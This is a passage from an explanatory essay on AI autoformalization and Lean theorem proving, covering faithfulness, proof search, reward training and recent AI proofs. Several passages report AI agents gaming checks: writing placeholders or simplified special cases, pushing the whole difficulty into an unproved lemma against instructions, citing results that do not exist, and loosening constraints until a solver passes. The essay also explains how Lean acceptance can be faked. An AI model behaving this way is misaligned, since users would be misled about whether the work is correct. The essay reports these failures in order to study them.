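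Urban steered the agent but rarely corrected individual statements. By the end, the rules file was in its fourteenth version. Early on, the agent sometimes wrote placeholders or special cases instead of the general theorem. Urban considered this dangerous because the agent could forget what it had done and build on the simplified version. He told it to be careful, and once or twice asked it to look for inaccuracies. ChatGPT also wrote the assessment of 30 major results, and Urban warned that this assessment might be wrong. The project is strong evidence that checked proofs have become cheap to produce, but it didn't measure how many of the statements were faithful.

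Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) put much more work into faithfulness in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*. They turned a logic textbook into about 85,000 lines of Lean, mainly with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The agents mapped the book's concepts and their dependencies, and planned a Lean version of each concept. They wrote the definitions first, then the theorems and finally the proofs, looking for counterexamples to their own statements as they went. Experts still spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

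One of their corrections shows why this takes so long. The agent left out two side conditions on a rule of inference in the book, one of which appeared at the end of a long definition. Lean accepted the rule, although it now allowed unsound inferences. The mistake surfaced only when the agent kept failing to prove a later theorem and couldn't tell whether the theorem was hard or the definition was wrong. In other places, agents worked around a bad definition instead of fixing it, and the experts had to undo everything built on it.

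The team also tested 17 models on translating one item of the book at a time, with everything the item depended on already supplied in Lean. The best models passed 20.3% of the time. On whole subsections, every model scored below 10%. When the models could run Lean and revise their work, more of their subsections compiled, but no more of them passed. Lean's error messages help models correct the form of a translation but provide very little information about its meaning. The scores probably understate what models can do now, because the checker can reject a faithful translation that differs from the experts' version, and the tests predate GPT-6 Astra.

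The topology and logic projects produced broadly similar amounts of formal text, but the topology project cost about $100 while the logic project took half a year of expert labour. They used different books and proof assistants, but much of the gap comes from the work of finding out what the statements mean. Topos Institute (2026) noted that people had also checked and corrected the translations in the leading projects of 2025.

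This checking matters more when declarations depend on one another. An early lemma in the logic book relies on 79 Lean declarations. Errors compound as they do in a long deduction, so if each declaration has a 99% chance of being faithful, there is only about a 45% chance that all 79 are. A model that translates isolated sentences well may therefore still produce an unreliable library.

### Matching the statement to the paper

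Buzzard proposes testing any paper that comes with Lean code by finding the main theorem in the code, working out what it states, and comparing it with the main theorem in the paper. A mathematician who knows Lean can usually do this easily.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 results with code and reported that in about 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself.

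OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorems. By Buzzard's account, it only offered some Lean code with each paper, and his impression is that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. If so, most of the 38 cases are unfinished work, and 13% is not an error rate for machine translation. The other 250 or so may not all be faithful. Buzzard had no reason to expect them to fail, but for many of the papers nobody had yet done all the checks.

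The test gets harder when the statement depends on definitions that Mathlib, the human-reviewed Lean library, doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks Axiom's system proving the statement is the best evidence that it is right. The proof is good evidence against some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too loose, because adding extra groups to the list makes the theorem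 easier to prove.

Using another AI as the reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who looked at the results. One examined a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another found that the successes in an algebraic geometry book were exactly the results already in Mathlib. These inspections covered individual books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole collection, but the findings are bad enough to show that its AI reviewers were unreliable.

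Even a formal statement that matches a problem's published wording may be disputed, because the wording can miss what the people who posed the problem wanted to know. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seemed eligible for a million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole.

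OpenAI's October release also casts doubt on the order of events in Szegedy's argument. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, so the models probably reached many of those results by reasoning in ordinary mathematical prose, though training on formal proofs may have helped. Translation now looks more like a way to check a strong reasoner's work than a way to create one. Checking is still useful, since a sign error led to the retraction of three papers from the release, none of which had Lean code.

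### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem", including the halting problem (determining whether a given program will ever stop). They distinguish proof-finding from text translation. In proof-finding, someone has already stated a theorem correctly in Lean, and any valid proof counts as a success. Text translation requires the machine to preserve the meaning of every definition, theorem and argument in a paper or book.

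An AI system can find a valid proof of a theorem even when the original argument was wrong. For example, let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 and suppose a student wants to show that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The student factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 this gives −1 and p(0) is 1. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A student who saw that Lean accepted this proof and concluded that the original was correct would be mistaken.

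Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in the Navier–Stokes work, where OpenAI had published a Lean proof alongside the readable one. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) singled out the Lean proof as a neglected part of the news, because formal proofs had until very recently been "excruciatingly tedious" to produce. One lemma in the readable paper bounds the derivatives of a solution using four more derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem is weaker: it needs five, because its proof uses a cruder estimate. Elsewhere, the two versions give different bounds on the effect of pressure and argue for them differently. Neither discrepancy undermines the final theorem, which Lean has checked through a different argument. But the Lean code doesn't establish that the readable proof is correct, and Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether it is.

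Their impossibility result concerns translating text. Imagine a textbook that numbers all the polynomials of a certain kind. The author picks one, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is school algebra unless no such n exists, in which case r is undefined. For instance, if p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so no n qualifies. A careless translator may not notice the problem, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean then takes r to be 1 and accepts the remark.

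Finding out whether n exists can be extremely hard. To show that a particular n qualifies, one must rule out infinitely many possible solutions, which no program can do for every polynomial. Showing that no n qualifies requires finding a solution for each of infinitely many values. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with nine or more unknowns, no program can settle the question for every p, even with an oracle that solves the halting problem. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of n makes the question harder, with no upper bound on the difficulty. They use "any computational problem" to mean any problem that a program could solve by taking a finite number of nested limits. No single finite number of limits is enough for all these definitions.

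The theorem rules out a translator that answers every case and never makes a mistake, but it allows one that sometimes answers "I don't know", so it limits practice much less than the slogan suggests. Human translators built Mathlib without needing a solution to the halting problem. First-order logic is also undecidable, and provers for it are still useful.

A translator can also avoid the decision by writing the hidden assumption into the statement: "there is a smallest such n, and r satisfies the identity". This is a well-formed Lean statement whether or not n exists. If n doesn't exist, the statement is false and the textbook's author has made a mistake. Bertrand Russell treated "the present King of France" similarly in 1905. Whether the textbook is right remains undecidable, but that is a question of mathematics rather than translation. Bastounis and colleagues could reply that anyone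 who wants to validate a book needs that answer too. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) accepts their theorem but makes a similar distinction between listing the candidate readings of a sentence, which a program can always do, and choosing correctly among them, which no program can always do.

The failures that Bastounis and colleagues document don't depend on undecidable questions. Anyone who can read the two versions of the Navier–Stokes lemma can see that one has four where the other has five. The researchers' simpler explanation fits better: the software revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof. GPT-6 Astra identified each discrepancy in just over three minutes, although the prompts pointed it to the relevant passages. This is some evidence that models can now help find mistranslations, at least when told where to look.

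How much translation matters depends on the goal. A network and checker that together solve problems one at a time need a correct formal statement of each problem, and can then use any proof the checker accepts. A standalone program built from the world's textbooks needs the text itself translated, because its definitions have to be right before anyone asks it a question.

### Everyday problems and solvers

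For everyday problems, the language model usually translates the problem into a form that a solver can process, as in Logic-LM. SAT-LM, also from 2023, did this with the solver Z3, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024). In 2025, Mensfelt and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on translation into logic and logic programs, and another 16 on planning. In planning, the model describes the starting situation, the goal, and the possible actions, including what each action requires and changes. A separate program then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

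Suppose a clinic needs one nurse a day from Monday to Wednesday. Asha, Bo and Carla will each work one day. Asha can't do Monday, and Bo has to work the day after Carla. If the days are numbered 1 to 3, a language model might write:

```
A, B, C are different numbers from {1, 2, 3}
A ≠ 1
B = C + 1
```

The solver finds the only answer, which is Carla on Monday, Bo on Tuesday and Asha on Wednesday. If the model gets the last line backwards and writes C = B + 1, the solver again finds exactly one answer, with Bo on Monday and Carla on Tuesday. This answer is wrong, but the solver's output does not reveal the error. If the model instead writes B > C, meaning that Bo works on some later day than Carla, there are two answers, which might prompt someone to check the translation.

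Repair can make a translation worse. Suppose Bo would also rather not work on Tuesday, and the model adds B ≠ 2 as a strict rule. No rota now satisfies every rule, so the solver reports a contradiction and the model revises. It should treat Bo's wish as a preference and drop it. But it could instead delete A ≠ 1, and the solver would then return a rota with Asha on Monday, Carla on Tuesday and Bo on Wednesday. A loop that stops at the first solvable version has the same flaw as one that stops at the first proof Lean accepts.

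Everyday phrases can lack an exact formal meaning, a problem that is less common in mathematics. "Would rather not" has none, and how much weight it deserves depends on the clinic. There is also no equivalent of Mathlib with agreed definitions of a reasonable shift or a serious illness. Even physics is harder than pure mathematics in this respect. *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) keeps a person involved when translating physics into Lean, because specialised notation causes problems that current models and agents cannot yet solve.

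On the other hand, mistakes in everyday problems can be easier to catch. Asha can reject the rota at a glance without reading any constraints, but almost nobody can spot a bad definition among the 5,600 lines behind Axiom's theorem. People can't catch mistakes this way when the formal statements are meant to last and answer questions that nobody has asked yet. Mensfelt and colleagues also reviewed studies in which language models wrote ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the things in a field and how they relate. Software checked the syntax, but the researchers had to check the meaning by hand or by running test queries. The last step of Szegedy's argument, from mathematics to every other field, requires a great many formal statements like these.

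## Searching for proofs with a generator and a checker

Once a problem has a formal statement, a system still has to find a proof. Most current systems search for one in a loop. A language model, the generator, proposes a step or a whole proof. A proof assistant, the checker, accepts the proposal or returns an error message, which the model uses to revise it. Accepted proofs can become training data, so the next version of the model makes better proposals.

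### One proof, from draft to repair

Suppose the task is to prove in Lean that n² + n is even for every natural number n. A model might begin with a sketch:

```
theorem even_example (n : ℕ) : Even (n^2 + n) := by
  have h : n^2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  rw [h]
  sorry
```

A tactic is a command that carries out a step of a proof. Here `have` introduces an intermediate claim, `rw` uses that claim to rewrite the goal, and `sorry` stands in for a missing proof so that Lean can check the rest of the file. Lean accepts the sketch with a warning. The sketch splits the original problem into two smaller ones, proving that the two expressions are equal and proving that n(n + 1) is even.

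The first gap is routine algebra, and the tactic `ring` closes it. For the second, the model might try `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic on whole numbers. Lean reports that `omega` failed. With that message added to its input, the model tries a Mathlib theorem instead, which says that the product of two consecutive natural numbers is even:

```
  exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
```

Lean accepts this and no `sorry` remains, so the proof is finished. On a research problem, a model may go through thousands of such drafts and repairs.

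### The arithmetic of search

At any point in a proof there are many tactics to try, and most lead nowhere. If thirty are plausible at each step and the proof takes twenty steps, there are 30^20, or about 3.5 × 10^29, possible sequences. A computer checking a billion sequences a second would need about 11 trillion years to check them all.

A model trained to guide the search gives good tactics a much higher probability than bad ones. Suppose a theorem has only one proof, which is 20 tactics long. A model that picks the right tactic half the time at each step will write the whole proof about once in a million tries. At 70% per step, it succeeds about once in 1,250 tries, and at 90% about once in eight. Real theorems usually have many proofs, which makes the search easier, but most tactics also need details, such as which Mathlib theorem to apply, which makes it harder. Either way, a fairly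 modest improvement in the model's guesses can make a proof practical to find.

Even a good guide usually fails on a hard problem, so fast checking also matters a lot. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 attempts for this chance to reach 95%. An expert who took an hour to check each attempt would need about a year and a half of full-time work, while Lean, at twenty seconds each, would finish in under 17 hours on one machine.

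The checker also has to be extremely good at rejecting invalid proofs. About three of the 3,000 attempts will be valid. A checker that wrongly accepted 1% of the invalid ones would let through about thirty, so roughly ten out of every eleven accepted proofs would be wrong. A language model is therefore a poor substitute for a proof assistant in a long search, even if its judgement is usually right.

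*Eureka* (2026) describes a prover that spent 86% of its running time generating text and only 9% checking it in Lean. It proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formal statements from a difficult undergraduate mathematics competition, at an average cost of $0.17 per problem, counting failed attempts. Most other systems that solved at least 99% of the collection reported costs between $3.52 and $74. The prover's underlying model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had no special training for the task. Solutions to Putnam problems are widely available in prose, so the result is stronger evidence that Lean proofs have become cheap to write than that the prover can reason originally.

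Checking is not always quick, though. In *h1* (2026), another prover ran into Lean's time limits on every attempt at Erdős problem 125.

### Training on a score of 0 or 1

Reinforcement learning uses the checker's verdict as a reward. Let x be a formal statement and y an attempted proof. The model, with weights θ, writes y with probability π_θ(y | x). The reward r(x, y) is 1 if Lean accepts y as a proof of x, and 0 otherwise. Training tries to find weights that maximise

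```
J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ]
```

where E means the average over problems x from the training set and proofs y that the model writes for them. Because the reward is always 0 or 1, J is simply the proportion of attempts that succeed.

Nobody can calculate this average exactly, since there are far too many possible proofs. Instead, the training software samples some attempts and adjusts the weights in the direction

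```
E[ (r(x, y) − b(x)) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]
```

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in the model's weights that most increases the quantity after it, here the log probability of writing y. The baseline b(x) is an estimate of how often the model succeeds on problem x. If two of eight attempts succeed, for example, b(x) is 0.25. Each success then gets a multiplier of 0.75, which makes similar proofs more likely, and each failure gets −0.25, which makes similar attempts less likely.

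If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. On hard problems success is rare, a difficulty known as sparse reward. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, the chance of any success in 64 attempts is about 6%. If it solves the problem once in ten tries, the chance is above 99%. Training therefore works best on problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. To find enough of them, a developer needs a large supply of statements at many levels of difficulty, which is why Szegedy wanted to translate the mathematical literature.

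The score also doesn't measure how close a failed attempt came, so a proof with one wrong line gets the same 0 as a page of nonsense. Lean's error messages help within a single attempt because they identify the line that failed, but they don't show whether the overall strategy was good.

### From tree search to agents

*OEIS Open* (2026) describes AlphaProof as a specialised system that searches the tree of Lean proof steps. The theorem is the root of the tree, and each tactic, or proof step, is a branch. After each tactic, Lean returns the goals that remain, and the search continues from there. If a tactic splits a goal into several cases, the search has to prove all of them. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning guides the search towards promising branches, much as in DeepMind's earlier programs for chess and Go. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together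 reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The advantage of step-by-step search is that Lean rejects a bad step before the system builds anything on it. But this kind of search is weak at planning. A long proof often depends on choosing the right intermediate claim, and a system that considers one tactic at a time has trouble finding a claim that only becomes useful fifty steps later.

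More recent systems mostly use agents that plan before attempting a proof. In *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the model breaks a problem into lemmas in ordinary language, translates them into Lean, and samples proofs of each. A controller uses the failed attempts to estimate the likely cost and success of another try, then either continues or starts again with different lemmas. On part of PutnamBench, this cut the cost by 28.2% on average without reducing performance. Failed proofs are useful even when no part of them can be reused, because they help the controller detect a bad plan. In *Turing Agent* (2026), one agent translates the theorem statement itself, and another splits up and repairs the proof.

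Searching over steps can still be economical on easier theorems. *VERITAS* (2026) reports a cost of less than one cent per theorem on a set of 244. Its search first tries standard tactics that need no language model, then requests several suggestions at once from the model. It made 400 to 540 model calls per run, compared with 1,300 to 4,900 for competing methods.

Splitting a problem into lemmas also works on a very large scale if someone already knows the proof. A team of Claude agents run by Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens of output. The version that Lean checked in August 2026 had 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, according to Anthropic's technical report. The agents filled a huge number of small gaps, but the plan closely followed the one Andrew Wiles published in 1995.

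### Trying hundreds of open problems

A fairer test of discovery is to give a system unsolved problems and report its failures as well as its successes. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, this way on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. People had already stated all of these problems in Lean.

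Problem 125 illustrates how the system works. Let A be the numbers whose base 3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, ...), and let B be the numbers whose base 4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, ...). The question is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B make up at least some fixed positive fraction of the numbers up to N, however large N gets. There are more than enough pairs to cover every number, so counting pairs doesn't settle it.

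In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, the agent guessed that the answer was no and wrote a proof sketch with several gaps. It then used AlphaProof as a tool to fill them, and AlphaProof closed all but one, which contained most of the difficulty. In its notes, the agent called this remaining lemma "too monolithic" and split it into parts. It planned to find powers of 3 and 4 that are very close together, show that the sums leave large gaps at those scales, and combine the two facts. After a few more revisions, AlphaProof proved all the parts.

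The full system ran many such agents together. A shared database stored their sketches, so each new agent could build on an earlier sketch. Choosing which sketches to build on was hard because Lean gives the same result for every unfinished proof. The researchers therefore had a cheaper language model compare sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and converted its comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The search stopped after 3,000 rounds if it had found no proof.

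It solved nine of the 353 problems, or about 2.5%. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The team checked by hand that each Lean statement matched what Erdős had asked, and in two cases the system's first proof had exposed an ambiguity in the wording.

The researchers also used Gemini to translate 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences and their known or suspected properties. Before trying to prove a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few terms of the real sequence, a simple check that catches some mistranslations. It found proofs of 44 conjectures, about 9%, that passed a manual review.

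Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of each solved Erdős problem at a few hundred dollars. They acknowledge that this excludes the cost of finding out which problems the system could solve. If each of the 353 runs had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem. The true figure may be higher, since failed runs continued until they reached the limit.

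### The simple agent did nearly as well

The most useful part of the study for judging the pathways is a later comparison. The researchers built a basic agent from the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean, without AlphaProof, a shared database or ratings. The agent revised a proof until Lean accepted it or the episode ended, wrote a note for later episodes on what it had learned, and started another episode. With 100 independent attempts at each problem, it solved all nine.

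The full system was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as expensive on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof searching alone nor basic agents built on smaller language models solved any of the nine. The full system's extra components therefore helped on the hardest problems, but the strength of the language model mattered much more.

The researchers chose the nine problems after the full system had solved them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the basic agent would have solved any of the other 344. If anything, this choice favoured the full system, which makes it impressive that the basic agent solved all nine.

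Tsoukalas and colleagues credit both better language models and feedback from Lean. Their experiment supports the first explanation better, because they showed that smaller models failed but didn't test a strong model that could use Lean only at the end.

Consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson, better general models replaced much of the specialised search in these results, but they did not replace the symbolic checker. *OEIS Open* used a similarly simple design, giving a language model a command line, a text editor, a way to see its remaining budget, and a container with Lean and other mathematical software. Its agents could spend up to $50 on each conjecture in the full set.

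### Which limits have mattered

Undecidability is one of two theoretical limits on proof search that training cannot remove. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has statements that it can neither prove nor refute, and by Church and Turing's result, no program can always recognise these statements in advance. So an agent stuck on an open conjecture can't be sure that a proof exists.

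The other is how long the search can take in the worst case. In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about a machine that looks for proofs of length n. As 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) recounts, Gödel observed that if the search took only about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave yes-or-no questions entirely to the machine. Stephen Cook made the question precise in 1971. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Finding a proof of limited length is a typical NP problem. If P ≠ NP, as most experts believe, no program can quickly find a short proof in every case where one exists.

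Neither limit explains much about the failures so far. The searches ran out of budget long before undecidability could matter, and a run that stops after 3,000 rounds is almost no evidence about whether a proof exists. A program could still be fast on most of the problems people care about despite the worst-case limit. Mathematicians tend to work on questions with some structure to exploit, and those could be much easier than the hardest statements of the same length.

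Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best failed proof sketches and found that the agent often put the whole difficulty of the problem into a single lemma, which restated the original theorem in slightly different words and was left unproved with `sorry`. Telling the agent not to do this didn't stop it. Other sketches relied on "known results" that did not exist. The agents could do the routine work around a proof, but they hadn't found the main idea. Without a checker that required a complete proof, some of these sketches might have passed for solutions.

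More recent models have pushed this limit back, at least a little. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI models on 68 open Erdős problems, chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per attempt and formal verification of every solution. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at about $10,000 per solution, and the other four solved none. In additional runs, two conjectures were solved in only one of three attempts, and four of the solutions cost more than $300. Spending more helps, but nobody yet knows how quickly the returns diminish.

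Researchers have partly worked around the problem of sparse reward. AlphaProof Nexus used Elo ratings to try to replace a yes-or-no verdict with a graded one. The basic agent solved the same nine problems without these ratings, so sparse reward was probably not the main obstacle in that study. It is harder to judge how much sparse reward slows training, where a problem that a model never solves contributes nothing to the weights.

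### Where the ideas of late 2026 came from

In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues thought that even most Erdős problems were out of reach, "let alone problems that require extensive new theory". By the end of November, AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. This is a huge advance in capability, but how far it supports a symbolic pathway depends on how the models found the proofs. If a model worked out an argument in ordinary mathematical prose and then translated it into Lean, Lean certified the discovery but contributed little to it. If the model found the argument by writing Lean and responding to the errors, the symbolic part was essential to the discovery.

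The Erdős and OEIS results are the best examples of discovery in formal code. The agents worked on Lean files from beginning to end, and people wrote the readable versions later. But the agents also reasoned in prose, writing plans between edits, and the decision to split up the hard lemma in problem 125 came from one of these plans.

According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro gave a response in ordinary language, and Harmonic's prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof based on it. Someone then ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof, and the paper's author worked with ChatGPT to extract a human-readable version. The informal response and the formal proof were both necessary, and it is hard to say which counts as the discovery.

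For other Erdős problems, the prose proof clearly came before the formal one. *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalised an existing paper on problem 1051, which DeepMind's agent Aletheia had solved some months earlier. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system of the same name made partial progress on problem 539. Human experts checked its proof, and a coding agent separately formalised the main parts.

In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The conjecture is about how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain formulas. The determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers are the same sum, except that half of the determinant's terms have minus signs. There are fast methods for computing the determinant, but the conjecture implies that there are none for the permanent over ordinary numbers, because the number of operations needed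 would eventually outgrow every fixed power of the table's size.

Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP within about four hours of each other in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal research version of Claude discovered Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, the Chinese journalist 张 (2026) describes Claude as converting the proof into Lean, which suggests that the argument came before the code. OpenAI's paper also has a formal version, which 新智元 puts at about 440,000 lines. The Lean file doesn't show whether OpenAI's model found the argument in prose or in code.

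A model that explores ideas in prose can reject a bad one after half a page, before writing a much larger amount of code. Anthropic's proof has roughly a thousand lines of Lean for each page of the paper, although some of those lines cover background that the paper takes for granted. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggested in September that this ratio would probably be very large in theoretical computer science, and gave that as a reason why people had formalised so few of the field's theorems.

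### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. If it is true, the number of primes below any given size stays very close to a known estimate. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove it. The attempt failed, but Claude raised the proven minimum for the proportion of zeros on the line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that Claude wrote up its findings as a paper, which two of the company's mathematicians studied. Meanwhile, Claude worked with another employee on a Lean version.

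One of those mathematicians, Levent Alpöge, announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account at length, and the account is almost entirely about mathematical ideas. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then went well beyond his suggestions. The difficulty was that an earlier proof of a related theorem had relied on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Ideas from the simplified setting led them to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

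Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had "also formalized the arguments", which again suggests that the arguments came first. His expertise and his months of work with Claude also matter. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting by Quanta that contrasts this with OpenAI's October release, where most results came from a single prompt.

But Alpöge published no conventional paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Torres, he explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which nobody could have refereed. Even a very careful author would have struggled to get a text that long right. If errors on different pages are independent, a 50% chance of having no errors at all requires an error rate below about one page in 360,000. Claude could hardly have written so much correct mathematics in a single pass, so Lean probably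 caught many mistakes while the proof was being built. If so, the ideas came from prose, but the proof could not have reached its final form without a checker.

Checking the finished proof was easy by comparison. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the whole exported proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof the day after the announcement (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within five days of the announcement, a team at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines.

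### What kind of reasoner the results support

OpenAI's October release is the clearest case of discovery without published formal proofs, since more than half of its 722 papers had no Lean code. The models may still have used Lean while they worked. Torres, again following Quanta, counts 377 results in the release, so some results may have more than one paper.

Together, the results are strong evidence that a network plus a checker can do mathematics at the highest level, but weaker evidence that such a system gets its best ideas by searching through formal proofs. In the most impressive cases, the important ideas seem to have come from a network reasoning in prose, with Lean catching mistakes and certifying the result.

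These proofs give almost no support to the idea of a standalone program, because a language model produced every one of them, and a file containing a finished proof doesn't include a method for finding others.

The discoveries in prose fit best with a network that reasons in its weights, although the three retractions from OpenAI's release show that such reasoning is still unreliable without a check. To measure how much the checker contributes to discovery, researchers could give one model the same open problems and the same budget under two conditions. In one, the model could use Lean throughout. In the other, it would work in prose and submit only its finished arguments for formalisation. If it solved about as many problems either way, feedback from Lean would not explain its ability to find proofs.

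## Checking the checker and maintaining a machine-written library

A mathematician who finds a strange result in a paper may doubt it and look for the mistake. A symbolic reasoner that builds on its own results is less protected against errors, because every theorem the checker accepts can become a premise for the next one. So the checker has to be right about each theorem, and the theorems it accepts have to be usable in later proofs.

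### What the kernel checks

A proof written in Lean is a set of instructions. A part of Lean called the elaborator carries them out and produces a proof term, a version of the proof with every detail filled in. The kernel then checks that this term proves the statement. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the term to a certificate in cryptography, which a small trusted program can check even if it came from an untrusted source.

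For the river deduction, the term is `rule wharfe ouse humber h1 h2`. The kernel takes `rule`, which holds for any x, y and z, and substitutes the three names. This gives "if D wharfe ouse and D ouse humber, then D wharfe humber". It then compares the first condition with `h1` and the second with `h2`. Both match, and the conclusion is the statement to be proved. If `h1` and `h2` are swapped, the first comparison fails, so Lean rejects that version. Checking a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is much the same kind of work, repeated an enormous number of times.

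The kernel can't check meaning. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* gives small examples in which altered definitions let an apparent proof of 2 + 2 = 5 pass two separate kernels. The kernel also can't prevent faults elsewhere in Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean seeming to accept a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up text, outside the kernel.

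### Compiling the code and listing the axioms

Buzzard's post on Xena poses four questions to ask about machine-written Lean code, starting with whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists the other three: whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts it.

Compiling means running the elaborator and kernel over every file. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He reported in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that the code compiled there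 but took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three, including the axiom of choice. But anyone can add another, and a dishonest author could add Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. It also reveals gaps in a proof, because the placeholder `sorry` invokes a special axiom, as Adam Mickiewicz University's *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains.

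A tool called comparator automates much of this. The user supplies one file with the statement to be proved and another with the proposed proof. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, comparator guarantees that the proof is of the same statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel. This guarantee holds only if the kernel is correct and nobody has already tried to compile the proof file, because code in that file could have altered the one containing the statement.

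### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

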